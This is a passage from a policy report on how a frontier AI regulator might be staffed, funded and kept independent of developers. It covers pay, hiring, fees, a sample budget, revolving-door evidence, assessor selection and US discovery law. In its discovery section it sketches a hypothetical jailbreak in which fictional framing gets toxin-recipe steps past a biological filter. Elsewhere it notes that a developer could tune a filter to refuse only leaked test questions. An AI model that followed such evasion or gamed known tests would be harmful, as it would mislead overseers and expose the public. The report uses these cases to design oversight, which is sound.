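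Starting in 1989, Congress exempted the main American financial regulators from the ordinary federal pay scale and told them to keep their pay comparable with one another's. That helps them compete with other agencies for staff, but it doesn't tie their salaries to what banks pay. The PCAOB, which inspects auditors, is legally a private nonprofit corporation, so federal pay limits don't apply to its staff. However, the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget and can use that power to hold salaries down. Both arrangements have supported large inspection staffs for years, but those inspectors come from established professions with thousands of qualified members, and frontier AI evaluation has no such pool.

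Direct hiring lets an agency skip parts of the normal recruitment process. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would let the Commerce Secretary appoint CAISI's scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the usual rules on appointment, grading and pay. It would also remove the limit of 15 on experts NIST can hire under a similar power. Pay could not exceed the Vice President's salary, which is less than a third of $1 million. This cap supports Thomas's claim that Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million, which he uses to argue for an industry-funded body.

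Even with faster hiring, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has replaced experienced staff much more slowly than it cut them. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that CISA lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, in the first months of President Trump's second term. A federal programme called US Tech Force has hired nearly 500 engineers from the private sector, and CISA waived its own hiring limits to add more than 200 people. In June the homeland security secretary said that CISA probably needed around 600 more employees and that hiring them could take a year.

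A regulator that pays well and hires quickly must still wait for recruits to get security clearance. About 250 of CISA's prospective hires were waiting for clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). AISI also requires clearance and normally expects candidates to have lived in Britain for the previous five years, though it may consider applicants of any nationality. In the United States, Thomas says, foreign nationals can't obtain the clearances that sensitive biological and cyber testing would need. That rules out many engineers at American AI companies. A regulator could reduce the delay by starting new staff on work that involves no secrets, such as testing models that anyone can download.

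Clearance delays matter most for fixed-term posts. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", and some AISI staff use the same phrase for their time there. A tour makes the pay cut temporary, which is probably why it appeals to people with mortgages and well-paid alternatives. But an engineer who comes for two years and waits six months for clearance spends a quarter of her tour unable to read sensitive files. She may also be inspecting a developer she plans to rejoin. The regulator needs some permanent staff, at least so that someone remembers what a company promised three years ago.

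Secondments let people work at the regulator while their usual employer keeps their job open. CAISI can already borrow staff from other agencies, and IFP lists exchanges with outside institutions among its short-term options, though it considers them far too small to meet the need. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentions guest researchers. Thomas proposes that developers second employees to the committees that draft technical rules, where current knowledge is very important. Developers' employees shouldn't assess their own employer or see a rival's secrets, so universities and national laboratories are better sources of inspectors.

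Nguyen and colleagues propose scholarships tied to service, which intelligence agencies use to compete with private employers. The government pays for a student's education, and the student must then work for it for several years. This could produce a steady supply of junior evaluators, but a student who starts in 2027 is unlikely to lead an assessment before 2030. The scheme also fails if a hiring freeze leaves graduates with no post to fill. Nguyen and colleagues want it to be part of a proper profession, with stable careers and rules on conflicts of interest, so that people don't treat evaluation only as a step towards a job at a developer.

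A regulator can contract experts by the day for rarer skills. For example, it might need a specialist in one family of viruses for three weeks a year, which is too little work for a full-time job. IFP sets aside 10% of staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants. The regulator still needs someone on staff who can judge the quality of the contractors' work.

### Where the money comes from

CAISI depends on money that Congress appropriates each year. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to the $26 million that IFP estimates for a minimal version of CAISI. IFP estimates that doing everything the administration's own AI plan assigns to CAISI would cost $84 million. A separate House bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI a legal basis and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment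 for that amount in June but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

Annual budget votes give politicians an easy way to punish an agency for an unwelcome finding without criticising the finding or changing the law. They can leave the budget flat while salaries and computing costs rise. Companies can lobby for a flat budget too, although OpenAI has so far asked for more money for CAISI. The White House has similar influence. Some people told the Associated Press that moving CAISI's staff closer to the President might bring it more funding. That would also give the staff a reason to avoid displeasing him. Britain also funds AISI from taxes, but AISI reports long-term commitments, which make it easier to promise recruits that their jobs will exist in three years.

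Fees on regulated companies can provide steadier funding. Congress requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover nearly all of its budget from applicants and licensees, and the commission bills them by the hour for many reviews. Congress still decides how much the commission may spend, so the fees save taxpayers money but don't make the commission independent of politicians. Hourly billing also gives companies a reason to complain about thorough reviews.

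The Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies user fees since 1992. The money paid for more reviewers, and decisions came faster. In return, the agency commits to target times for reviews. It negotiates these with the industry before Congress renews the programme every five years, and many reviewers could lose their jobs if Congress failed to renew it. A deadline negotiated this way could be worse for an AI regulator than a tight budget. If a missed deadline allowed a model's release to go ahead, as under OpenAI's June proposal, the companies waiting for approval would have a say in how much time the regulator got.

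Industry money brings other risks. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds, which undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is weaker for a compulsory fee, because a bond issuer could switch to a more generous agency, whereas a developer would have to pay the same regulator whatever the regulator found. It fits much better where a developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Nguyen and colleagues would use only non-industry money to define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and would put company money into shared testing tools.

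Companies can also contribute in kind. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is not a regulator, and credits probably cost a developer less than their face value. But if a regulator relied on free credits for its tests, the companies it was testing could stop the tests by withdrawing the credits. A bill called the EPIC Act raises a similar question about dependence on companies, because it would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could pay for fellowships supporting NIST and CAISI.

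The June draft would let CAISI charge fees to the organisations that verify developers' safety and to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fees could not exceed its costs. CAISI could spend them without a further vote in Congress, so the annual vote would no longer be a source of pressure on the part of its budget that fees cover. But CAISI would have to set the fees through a public rulemaking, which companies could delay with objections and lawsuits. The section that creates CAISI and its fees would also expire after three years, so someone offered a job in the second year would know that it might not last beyond the third.

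With so few developers paying, losing one would raise the bill for the rest. If five shared the cost equally and one left the market, the other four would each have to pay 25% more. Thomas would avoid this with a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The money would then come from the whole industry, including people who run foreign and open models on American machines. A levy of 0.1% on $100 billion of computing spending would raise $100 million. Thomas also wants the law to set upper and lower limits, so that nobody could underfund the body or let it grow unchecked.

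The levy would spread the influence less widely than Thomas hopes. Google, Microsoft and Amazon own much of the computing power, and they also develop models or hold stakes in companies that do. They could lobby over the rate or what counts as computing spending. The levy's income would also fall in a downturn, possibly just as developers were cutting their own safety teams. Still, a levy with a guaranteed minimum seems the hardest of these systems for any one company or politician to use as a threat. A compulsory fee would be simpler to start with, provided the law fixed the formula long enough to outlast a single dispute.

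### An illustrative budget

Suppose a regulator oversees five developers, roughly the number of frontier laboratories Khan gives, and assesses each four times a year. Its 20 annual assessments would cover new releases and models that the companies use only internally. This would be faster than AISI's pace. DSIT, the British department responsible for AISI, reported in 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, which comes to about a dozen a year since it opened in late 2023.

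Each assessment takes ten people ten weeks. The team has four engineers, two security specialists, two biologists or chemists, an investigator and a lawyer. If each person can spend 40 weeks a year on assessments, the regulator needs 50 people for this work. It needs another 15 people to follow the developers between assessments, three for each, and 15 engineers to build new tests. That makes 80 specialists, including 35 engineers. IFP suggests one support post for every six to ten technical ones, so ten more people bring the total to 90.

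The team sizes here are assumptions. The cost per person and the percentages are IFP's.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 90 people at $350,000 | $31.5 million |
| Other overheads | 10% of staff costs | $3.2 million |
| Contracted experts | 10% of staff and overheads | $3.5 million |
| Computing power | 8% of staff and overheads | $2.8 million |
| **Total at government pay** | | **$41 million** |
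| Raising engineers' pay to $1 million | 35 people at about $805,000 extra | $28 million |
| More computing power | $1 million per assessment, less the $2.8 million above | $17 million |
| **Total with both additions** | | **$86 million** |

Paying the engineers at Thomas's benchmark would raise the budget by about two-thirds. The computing cost is harder to predict. IFP's 8% is only about $140,000 per assessment, and AISI has warned that a small computing budget can make a model look less capable than it is. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". The table leaves out secure buildings and large trials with human participants, either of which could add millions.

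The number of assessments matters even more. If the companies released models often enough to require 40 assessments a year, the regulator would need about 146 staff. The cost would rise to roughly $66 million at government pay and $146 million with both additions.

The June draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million per person, that would pay for 100 people but no computers, offices or contractors. At IFP's rates, it would pay for about 220 people along with their overheads, outside experts and computing power. The draft's salary cap rules out paying $1 million per person, so CAISI could afford far more than 100 people but might struggle to hire the best engineers.

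On these assumptions, $100 million would cover 20 thorough assessments a year, even with high pay and generous computing. But the money would also have to cover other work, because the draft gives CAISI 27 duties, including studying foreign models, finding ways to detect synthetic content and advising on fraud. The draft leaves the main assessments of developers to licensed private organisations, which CAISI would supervise. Khan suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors, because it would have only about five laboratories to cover. Such a team seems affordable on $100 million a year, but that figure is only an authorisation, a ceiling on what Congress may later decide to spend. CAISI's actual appropriation in 2026 would have covered less than a third of the staff costs in the table, with nothing left for computing.

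## Keeping inspectors independent of the companies

A regulator that could afford 35 engineers would probably hire some of them from frontier developers and lose some back to the same companies. That creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards the interests of the companies it oversees. Suppose an inspector finds that one in 200 jailbreak attempts gets past a developer's biological filter, and she has to decide whether that is a serious fault. If she hopes to work for the developer, she may call it minor. If she used to work there, she may trust her old colleagues too readily, and if she still owns shares in the company, a serious finding could lose her money. If she sits with the safety team every day, she may come to believe their explanations of why some failures are unavoidable. And if she can't run the test herself, she may have to accept what the developer's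 experts tell her.

These problems need different remedies. Selling her shares, for example, wouldn't help an inspector who can't run the test.

### Does the prospect of a job make officials lenient?

The strongest evidence that officials favor companies that may later hire them comes from patent examiners, who decide whether inventions deserve patents. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied US examiners, some of whom later joined firms that file patent applications. Boult's *Granted patents a result of revolving door* reports that the sample covered more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications, and that about 1,000 of the examiners left for such firms. Comparing decisions from the same year and field of technology, Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them.

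Several results count against the possibility, raised in Marginal Revolution's *Revolving Door Patent Examiners* (2018), that examiners simply want to work for firms with better applications. The leniency disappeared during the dot-com bust and the Great Recession, when firms were hiring few examiners, and then came back, according to VoxEU's *Revolving doors and regulatory capture*. Examiners were also lenient towards other firms near their eventual employer, as the Cato Institute's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* explains, and an examiner who wanted to live in that area might have hoped to join any of them. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that the patents in question made broader claims and that later patents cited them less, which suggests lower quality.

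Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seem to behave differently. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) tested whether lawyers who want jobs at defence firms go easy on those firms' clients or fight harder to show how good they are. The sample covered 336 lawyers and 284 enforcement actions from 1990 to 2007, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC tended to be more aggressive in referring cases to the Justice Department and naming chief executives as defendants, Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012) reports.

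The sample contains only cases that the SEC brought, so it would miss any case that a lawyer talked her colleagues out of bringing. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, accepted the findings but told The New York Times that no single study could track every effect of the revolving door. POGO's *Revolving Regulators* mentions cases, including the Stanford Ponzi scheme, in which the SEC's inspector general thought the revolving door appeared to have helped fend off enforcement or other oversight.

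*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traces the careers of more than 35,000 current and former banking regulators through their online CVs. About 10% of them moved between regulator and industry each year, as the economist John Cochrane (2014) notes. Lucca and colleagues found that more people moved in both directions when enforcement was intense, whereas one might expect more officials to leave for banks when enforcement was weak if they were trading leniency for jobs. They suggest that banks want people who have learned the rules on the inside, which they call "regulatory schooling". But the study followed careers rather than individual decisions, so it can't rule out favours to particular banks. Regulatory schooling also carries a risk, because officials who expect to sell their knowledge gain from complicated rules.

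*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on SEC staff inconclusive. Differences between the jobs may explain much of the disagreement among the wider studies. An SEC trial lawyer works in public against the firms that might hire her, so being tough improves her job prospects. Leniency may be more useful to a patent examiner, who makes many small decisions that hardly anyone checks, while applicants notice every patent granted.

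An AI inspector's job looks more like the examiner's. She would work in confidence, deal with a handful of companies and make judgements that the public could not check, like the one about the biological filter. The patent study also suggests that examiners are most lenient when firms are hiring heavily. A developer might still prefer to hire the inspector who found the most faults, particularly for its own testing team, but a regulator shouldn't count on that.

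### What went wrong at Boeing and KPMG

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to do some of the checking. These employees act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays and promotes them. The Boeing unit that did this work for the 737 MAX had roughly 1,500 employees, while the FAA office overseeing them had about 45.

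The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without pilot input. It relied on a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not know this, and the agency had left much of the assessment to Boeing. After false sensor readings, a Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

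The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of safety concerns and failed to pass them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived potential undue pressure.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and must review critical design features before delegating them. Manufacturers may not interfere with these employees' work and must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The agency had already taken back the final check on each new 737 MAX in 2019. It let Boeing resume that work in September 2025, but only in alternate weeks.

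An AI regulator could reasonably let a developer's staff rerun routine tests. It should be much more reluctant to let them test a new safeguard, because officials who don't yet understand the safeguard can't tell which parts of the work they can safely delegate.

The accounting firm KPMG obtained leaked information about inspections by its regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB inspects a sample of each large firm's audits, and KPMG had been doing badly in these inspections. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB official, Brian Sweet, who brought confidential inspection plans with him. Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB employee, passed information to KPMG while she was seeking a job there, which she got. Jeffrey Wada, who also wanted a job at KPMG, leaked more lists of audits to be inspected in 2016 and 2017. KPMG staff used the leaks to go back over the chosen audits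 before the inspectors arrived.

KPMG reported the leak in 2017 and dismissed staff involved. In 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams, and agreed to have an independent consultant review its ethics controls. The PCAOB tightened its own security and ethics controls.

Prosecutors in the KPMG cases treated the inspection plans as property that the defendants had obtained by fraud. In December 2022, in a case about leaked Medicare payment plans, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that a regulator's confidential plans were not property under the fraud laws. The ruling badly weakened the prosecutors' theory. A law creating an AI regulator should therefore make leaking test plans a separate offence.

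A developer that knew the regulator's virology questions in advance could tune its filter to refuse exactly those. To prevent this, the regulator could cut off access to test plans for anyone who starts discussing a job with a developer. It could also replace unused questions when someone who has seen them leaves. Paying virologists to write the replacements would be expensive, but a leaked test is of little use.

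### What the safeguards cost

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts that its inspectors will be close to the companies and tries to limit the effects. It normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant, so each has a colleague who can challenge their judgement. They can go anywhere in the plant without notice. The NRC bars them from owning shares in the companies it regulates and generally moves them after no more than seven years. These moves mean that families have to relocate and each new inspector has to learn a complicated plant. Having inspectors on site also doesn't guarantee that they will see a problem. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking boric acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid before workers found the hole in 2002.

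Rotation would disrupt AI inspectors' lives less, because several frontier developers are in or near San Francisco and an inspector could often switch to inspecting another company without moving house. If three inspectors were assigned to each developer for staggered three-year terms, with one replaced each year, two who knew the company would always remain.

A second team of inspectors can reveal whether the first has become lenient, which rotation doesn't do. In the United States, federal and state examiners take turns inspecting state-chartered banks on a preset schedule. According to the Hoover Institution, Seru compared their ratings and found that federal examiners were more likely to downgrade a bank and state examiners more likely to upgrade it. More banks failed in states whose examiners were relatively lenient. The comparison of ratings is fairly convincing because neither side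 chooses which banks to examine when. The link to bank failures is weaker evidence because states also differ in other ways.

An AI regulator could repeat some of its tests using inspectors who have never worked with a developer and have not seen the first team's conclusions. If each assessment takes ten people ten weeks, repeating five a year would need 12 or 13 more specialists. That would cost about $4.5 million a year at IFP's estimate of $350,000 per employee.

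Daily contact with a company can influence inspectors even if none of them wants a job there. According to ProMarket, SEC lawyers deal constantly with defence lawyers but rarely with lawyers for investors suing the same companies, so they may absorb the defence side's scepticism about such lawsuits. AI inspectors could similarly hear a lot about the drawbacks of delaying a release and little about the people a bad release might harm. Regular meetings with public health officials and academic critics would be an inexpensive way to correct this, although inspectors couldn't show them the confidential evidence.

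Cooling-off periods restrict what officials may do after they leave. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's enforcement director, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not represent the firm's clients before the SEC for a year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that he could still advise them behind the scenes. The rule for senior bank examiners is stricter. For a year after leaving government, they may not take paid work at a bank they recently examined.

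Sheila Bair, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated. Seru and his co-authors disagreed, according to PBS, because they weren't convinced that the revolving door was to blame for weak regulation. Such a ban could also make it harder to recruit regulators. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of people who became bank regulators in 1988 were still in regulation three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The best educated tended to leave soonest.

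A one-year ban on working for any AI developer could cost a departing engineer most of a $1 million salary. The regulator could instead ban her only from joining developers she had inspected in the previous two years, and keep paying her during the ban. If seven engineers left each year on salaries of about $195,000, this would cost roughly $1.4 million a year. That seems a good use of money, because an inspector would have less reason to please a company that couldn't hire her immediately.

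An inspector who owns shares in an AI developer has a more direct conflict of interest, which a regulator can address by requiring her to sell them (divestment). US law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own investments, and officials who must sell can often defer the capital gains tax. But shares in an unlisted developer may be hard to sell quickly, and the seller gives up any future growth. An inspector who kept Anthropic shares could profit from a delay to an OpenAI model, so she would have to stay away from Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic itself, which would leave her with very little to inspect.

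Disclosure is much less burdensome than any of these rules. The SEC requires some former employees to file a statement before they represent a client in front of it, but POGO found cases over five years in which people may have failed to file. Publishing the names of inspectors' new employers would help outsiders notice a pattern, but it wouldn't stop an inspector from doing a company a favour.

### Who chooses the assessor

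The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US House of Representatives, relies on assessors hired by the developers. For the annual compliance audit, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

The rules for IVOs are less complete. The July text gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write requirements on conflicts of interest, including disclosure of an IVO's funding sources. To get a licence, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry. An IVO's lead assessor must certify in every report that the organisation is free from conflicts, and subcontractors must follow the same rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report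 each year on the IVOs' independence.

An IVO would lose its licence if a material change compromised its independence. It would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had not followed the IVO's recommendations. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, argues that competition between licensed organisations will improve their methods. The bill's sponsors say private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ*, 2026).

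But IVOs would compete for very few customers, because only the largest developers would have to hire one. If an IVO had three clients and one left after a critical report, it would lose about a third of its income. The section on IVOs neither repeats the ban on tying payment to results nor stops a developer from replacing an assessor it dislikes. It also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Their main punishment for careless work would therefore be losing their licence, which might happen only after a failure.

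The July bill leaves many of these problems to an official whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* says that a single line in the bill's definitions creates that official's office.

Good experimental evidence supports taking the choice of inspector away from the company. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a trial run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. About half of the 473 plants in the trial were randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other staff repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their emissions. Because the reforms were introduced together,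 the trial can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Repeating an uplift trial to check an AI inspector's work would also be much harder than measuring smoke a second time.

Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November. According to Targeted News Service, the bill would allow the government to assign assessors, but the full text had not yet been released. Whether this would make assessors more independent depends on who assigns them, whether the developer can object, and whether an assessor keeps the job after a critical report.

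| Who chooses | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic | It can avoid or drop critical assessors |
| The developer, from a licensed list | July text of the FRONTIER Act | A few large clients still control the assessors' income |
| The government, from a licensed list | Trahan's revision, as reported | Officials may choose a poor match or a political favourite |
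| Nobody, because officials do the testing | American AI Security Act | The government needs enough expert staff |

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency review models before release. Its sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, says that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

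Having the government assign assessors also has a political risk. Critics told AP that CAISI's closer ties to the White House might lead it to tone down its findings in deference to the industry. A company that can't choose its assessor may also lobby the person who does. Random assignment among IVOs with the right skills would make lobbying less useful. But it would require several qualified IVOs, and at first there might be only two or three.

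### Would strict rules exclude the best people?

A regulator that rejected everyone who had worked for a developer, owned its shares or might want to return would struggle to hire good engineers. Rules meant to prevent one kind of capture could therefore worsen another, in which the regulator depends on the companies' own experts, as the FAA did with Boeing.

This objection is much weaker for other staff. Of the 80 specialists in the earlier budget, 45 were not engineers, and most of them could come from outside the AI companies. Even for engineers, the strength of the objection depends on the rule. A ban on past employment excludes people permanently, while a ban on shares excludes only those who can't or won't sell. A short, paid cooling-off period probably deters fewer people than a lifetime ban. The regulator could hire a former Anthropic engineer, require her to sell her shares and keep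 her away from Anthropic's files for two years, while she inspects other developers.

IVOs need the same care, because the July text does not define independence from the AI industry. A sensible definition would exclude any organisation that is owned by a developer or gets most of its income from one. If the Under Secretary also excluded every organisation that had worked with a developer, METR and Apollo might not qualify, even though few outsiders have as much experience of testing frontier models.

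## How a disclosure to a regulator ends up in a lawsuit

Anyone who tests a developer's safeguards, whether a government inspector or a licensed assessor, creates records. If someone is later harmed, their lawyers would want those records. American law gives the lawyers several ways to obtain them, most of which work even if the records are marked "confidential".

### A near miss and its five documents

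Suppose that in June a chatbot user wraps questions about a toxin in a fictional story and gets several steps of a recipe past the developer's biological filter. An employee notices and closes the account before the user gets the rest. Nobody is hurt, but the near miss leaves five documents:

1. The raw system logs, with the user's prompts, the model's answers and the filter's scores.
2. An engineer's memo to her manager, in which she writes that the filter often misses fictional prompts and that she warned about this in April.
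3. A lawyer's analysis of whether the company must report the event and whether it would be liable for a repeat.
4. The company's report to the regulator on the event, its likely cause and the planned repair.
5. The regulator's finding that the filter was inadequate.

In August another user tries the same trick, gets the whole recipe and poisons a neighbour. The neighbour survives and sues the developer for negligence and for selling a defective product. The table shows what would usually happen to each document under federal law, ignoring the special statutes that protect disclosures to some regulators.

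| Document | Discovery from the company | Subpoena to a federal regulator | FOIA request | Effect of disclosure on privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System logs | Yes, perhaps as a sample without names | Possible, but the agency may refuse | Mostly withheld | No privilege to lose |
| Engineer's memo | Yes | Possible, but the agency may refuse | Mostly withheld | No privilege to lose |
| Lawyer's analysis | No, while it stays confidential | Only if the company handed it over | Mostly withheld | Usually lost |
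| Report to the regulator | Yes | Possible, but the agency may refuse | Mostly withheld | No privilege to lose |
| Regulator's finding | Yes, from the company's copy | Final version possible, drafts unlikely | Partly released | The company has no privilege in it |

### What the neighbour can get from the company

In a federal civil case, each side can demand anything relevant to a claim or defence, unless it is privileged or the burden of producing it is out of proportion to its value. The logs are relevant because they show what got past the filter, and the memo is relevant because it shows what the company knew in April. The company can't withhold a document just because it is embarrassing or secret.

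Courts have already ordered an AI company to produce large numbers of logs. News publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement first asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). The two sides agreed on a sample of 20 million, but OpenAI then proposed to hand over only the conversations that a keyword search linked to the plaintiffs' work. In January 2026 a district judge upheld an order to produce the whole sample with users' identities removed. The neighbour could similarly argue for a whole sample, because conversations in which the filter worked would help show how often it failed.

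Deleting the logs early might not solve the developer's problem either. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* describes a May 2025 order that made OpenAI keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. The duty to keep new logs ended that September, after the two sides negotiated a narrower arrangement.

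The lawyer's analysis is better protected. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, so the neighbour's lawyers can't ask the engineer what she told the company's lawyer. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so they can ask her what happened in April. Copying a lawyer into the engineer's memo wouldn't make the memo privileged.

If the lawyer expected a lawsuit, the work-product doctrine also protects material prepared for it. An opponent may obtain the factual parts if they badly need them and can't get them elsewhere, but courts protect the lawyer's own opinions much more strongly.

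A company can lose its privilege by how it defends itself. In the copyright case, OpenAI first said it had deleted two datasets because nobody was using them, and later claimed its reasons were privileged. Legal Reader's *OpenAI Ordered to Share Documents in Copyright Lawsuit* reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected these shifting claims and also ruled that OpenAI had put its state of mind at issue by denying wilful infringement. A developer that told a jury it had honestly believed its filter was adequate might face a similar demand for its lawyers' advice.

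### What the jury may see

A document can be discoverable without being admissible, so the neighbour's lawyers can read it but may not be able to show it to the jury. Federal rules generally let a plaintiff use an employee's statement about her own work against her employer, so the engineer's memo would probably be admissible. A witness would have to explain how the system produced the logs.

The regulator's finding is less certain to be admitted as evidence. Federal rules allow factual findings from an official investigation in a civil case, including conclusions based on the facts, unless the investigation seems untrustworthy. A judge could still exclude the finding if jurors seemed likely to defer to it instead of deciding the case themselves.

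A court may have to split the developer's report to the regulator, admitting some parts as evidence and excluding others. Federal courts generally don't admit later repairs as proof of negligence or a defect, because that would punish companies for fixing things. If the developer improved the filter after the poisoning, the neighbour couldn't use that improvement to prove that the old filter was defective. But the rule doesn't cover a repair made in July, before she was hurt, and it usually doesn't cover an investigation into what went wrong. California's version doesn't apply to strict product liability, where the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness.

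An inadmissible document can still be very useful to the neighbour. Her lawyers may use it to find the manager who ignored the April warning, or the company may settle because of it.

### Showing a lawyer's analysis to officials

A lawyer's privileged analysis of a near miss could be the best account of it, because the lawyer may have interviewed everyone involved. But if the developer gives the analysis to the regulator, it will usually have to give it to private litigants as well. Selective waiver would let the developer show the regulator a privileged document and still withhold it from those litigants.

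The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted selective waiver in *Diversified Industries, Inc. v. Meredith* (1978). Diversified had given the SEC a memorandum and a report by its lawyers. In a single paragraph, the court held that this was only a limited waiver, because a stricter rule might discourage companies from hiring independent lawyers to investigate wrongdoing.

The Tenth Circuit refused to follow it in the case of Qwest, a telephone company under investigation by the SEC and the Justice Department. Qwest gave the two agencies more than 220,000 pages of privileged documents under confidentiality agreements and withheld another 390,000. Shareholders suing the company then demanded the 220,000 pages. The court upheld an order to hand them over, with the lawyers' opinions redacted (Judge Murphy, *In re Qwest Communications International Inc*, 2006).

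Murphy reasoned that the privilege exists to help clients speak openly to their lawyers, and that selective waiver might discourage this, because employees might say less to a company lawyer if they knew their employer could easily pass on what they said to the government. He was also unimpressed by the confidentiality agreements, which let the agencies share the documents whenever this furthered their duties. Prosecutors had used some of the documents in a criminal trial and had kept no special record of where the rest went. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision (McGrath and Cross, 2006, *The Supreme Court Declines to Review Qwest on "Selective Waiver"*).

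The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, took the same view in a dispute over the rights to Superman. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer and producer, had reported the theft of documents from his office and given copies to prosecutors. The prosecutors had promised in a letter not to pass the documents to private parties unless a law or court order required it. Judge O'Scannlain (2012) held in *In re Pacific Pictures* that neither the letter nor a grand jury subpoena preserved the privilege. He added that Congress had considered selective waiver and declined to adopt it broadly. *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) reports that ten federal appeals courts had rejected the doctrine by then.

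Judge Danny Boggs, dissenting in an earlier case that Murphy discusses, thought courts were misjudging what plaintiffs gain when disclosure to a regulator destroys the privilege. A company may respond by keeping the document from everyone, and then the plaintiffs gain nothing. The argument is persuasive if the company would stay silent without the privilege, but much less so if it would tell the regulator anyway.

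O'Scannlain accepted that involuntary disclosure does not automatically destroy the privilege, but he held that complying with a subpoena is voluntary unless there is a threat of contempt. Oddly, a developer that made the regulator go to court for the analysis could therefore end up with more protection than one that cooperated and handed it over.

The developer can sometimes limit the damage. Murphy noted that a few courts had left open whether a very strict confidentiality agreement might preserve work-product protection. According to a Federal Circuit opinion, Federal Rule of Evidence 502(a) generally limits an express waiver to the document disclosed, unless fairness requires more, so the developer might lose its privilege in the analysis but not in every email to its lawyers.

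The simplest solution is to leave legal advice out of the report to the regulator. Officials mainly need facts, such as which prompt worked, how often and what the company changed. This works badly if the company runs its whole investigation through lawyers, because the best interview notes may then stay in the lawyers' files. Fear of waiving privilege may be one reason Anthropic excludes privileged material from the otherwise broad access it gives METR.

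### Why self-criticism rarely stays private

The engineer's memo is probably the most candid of the five documents, but it has almost no protection. Some companies have asked courts to recognise a privilege for self-critical analysis, an organisation's confidential review of its own mistakes. The idea dates from a 1970 case, *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital*, in which a federal judge in Washington protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings that reviewed patients' deaths. He feared doctors would stop criticising one another if lawyers could read the minutes.

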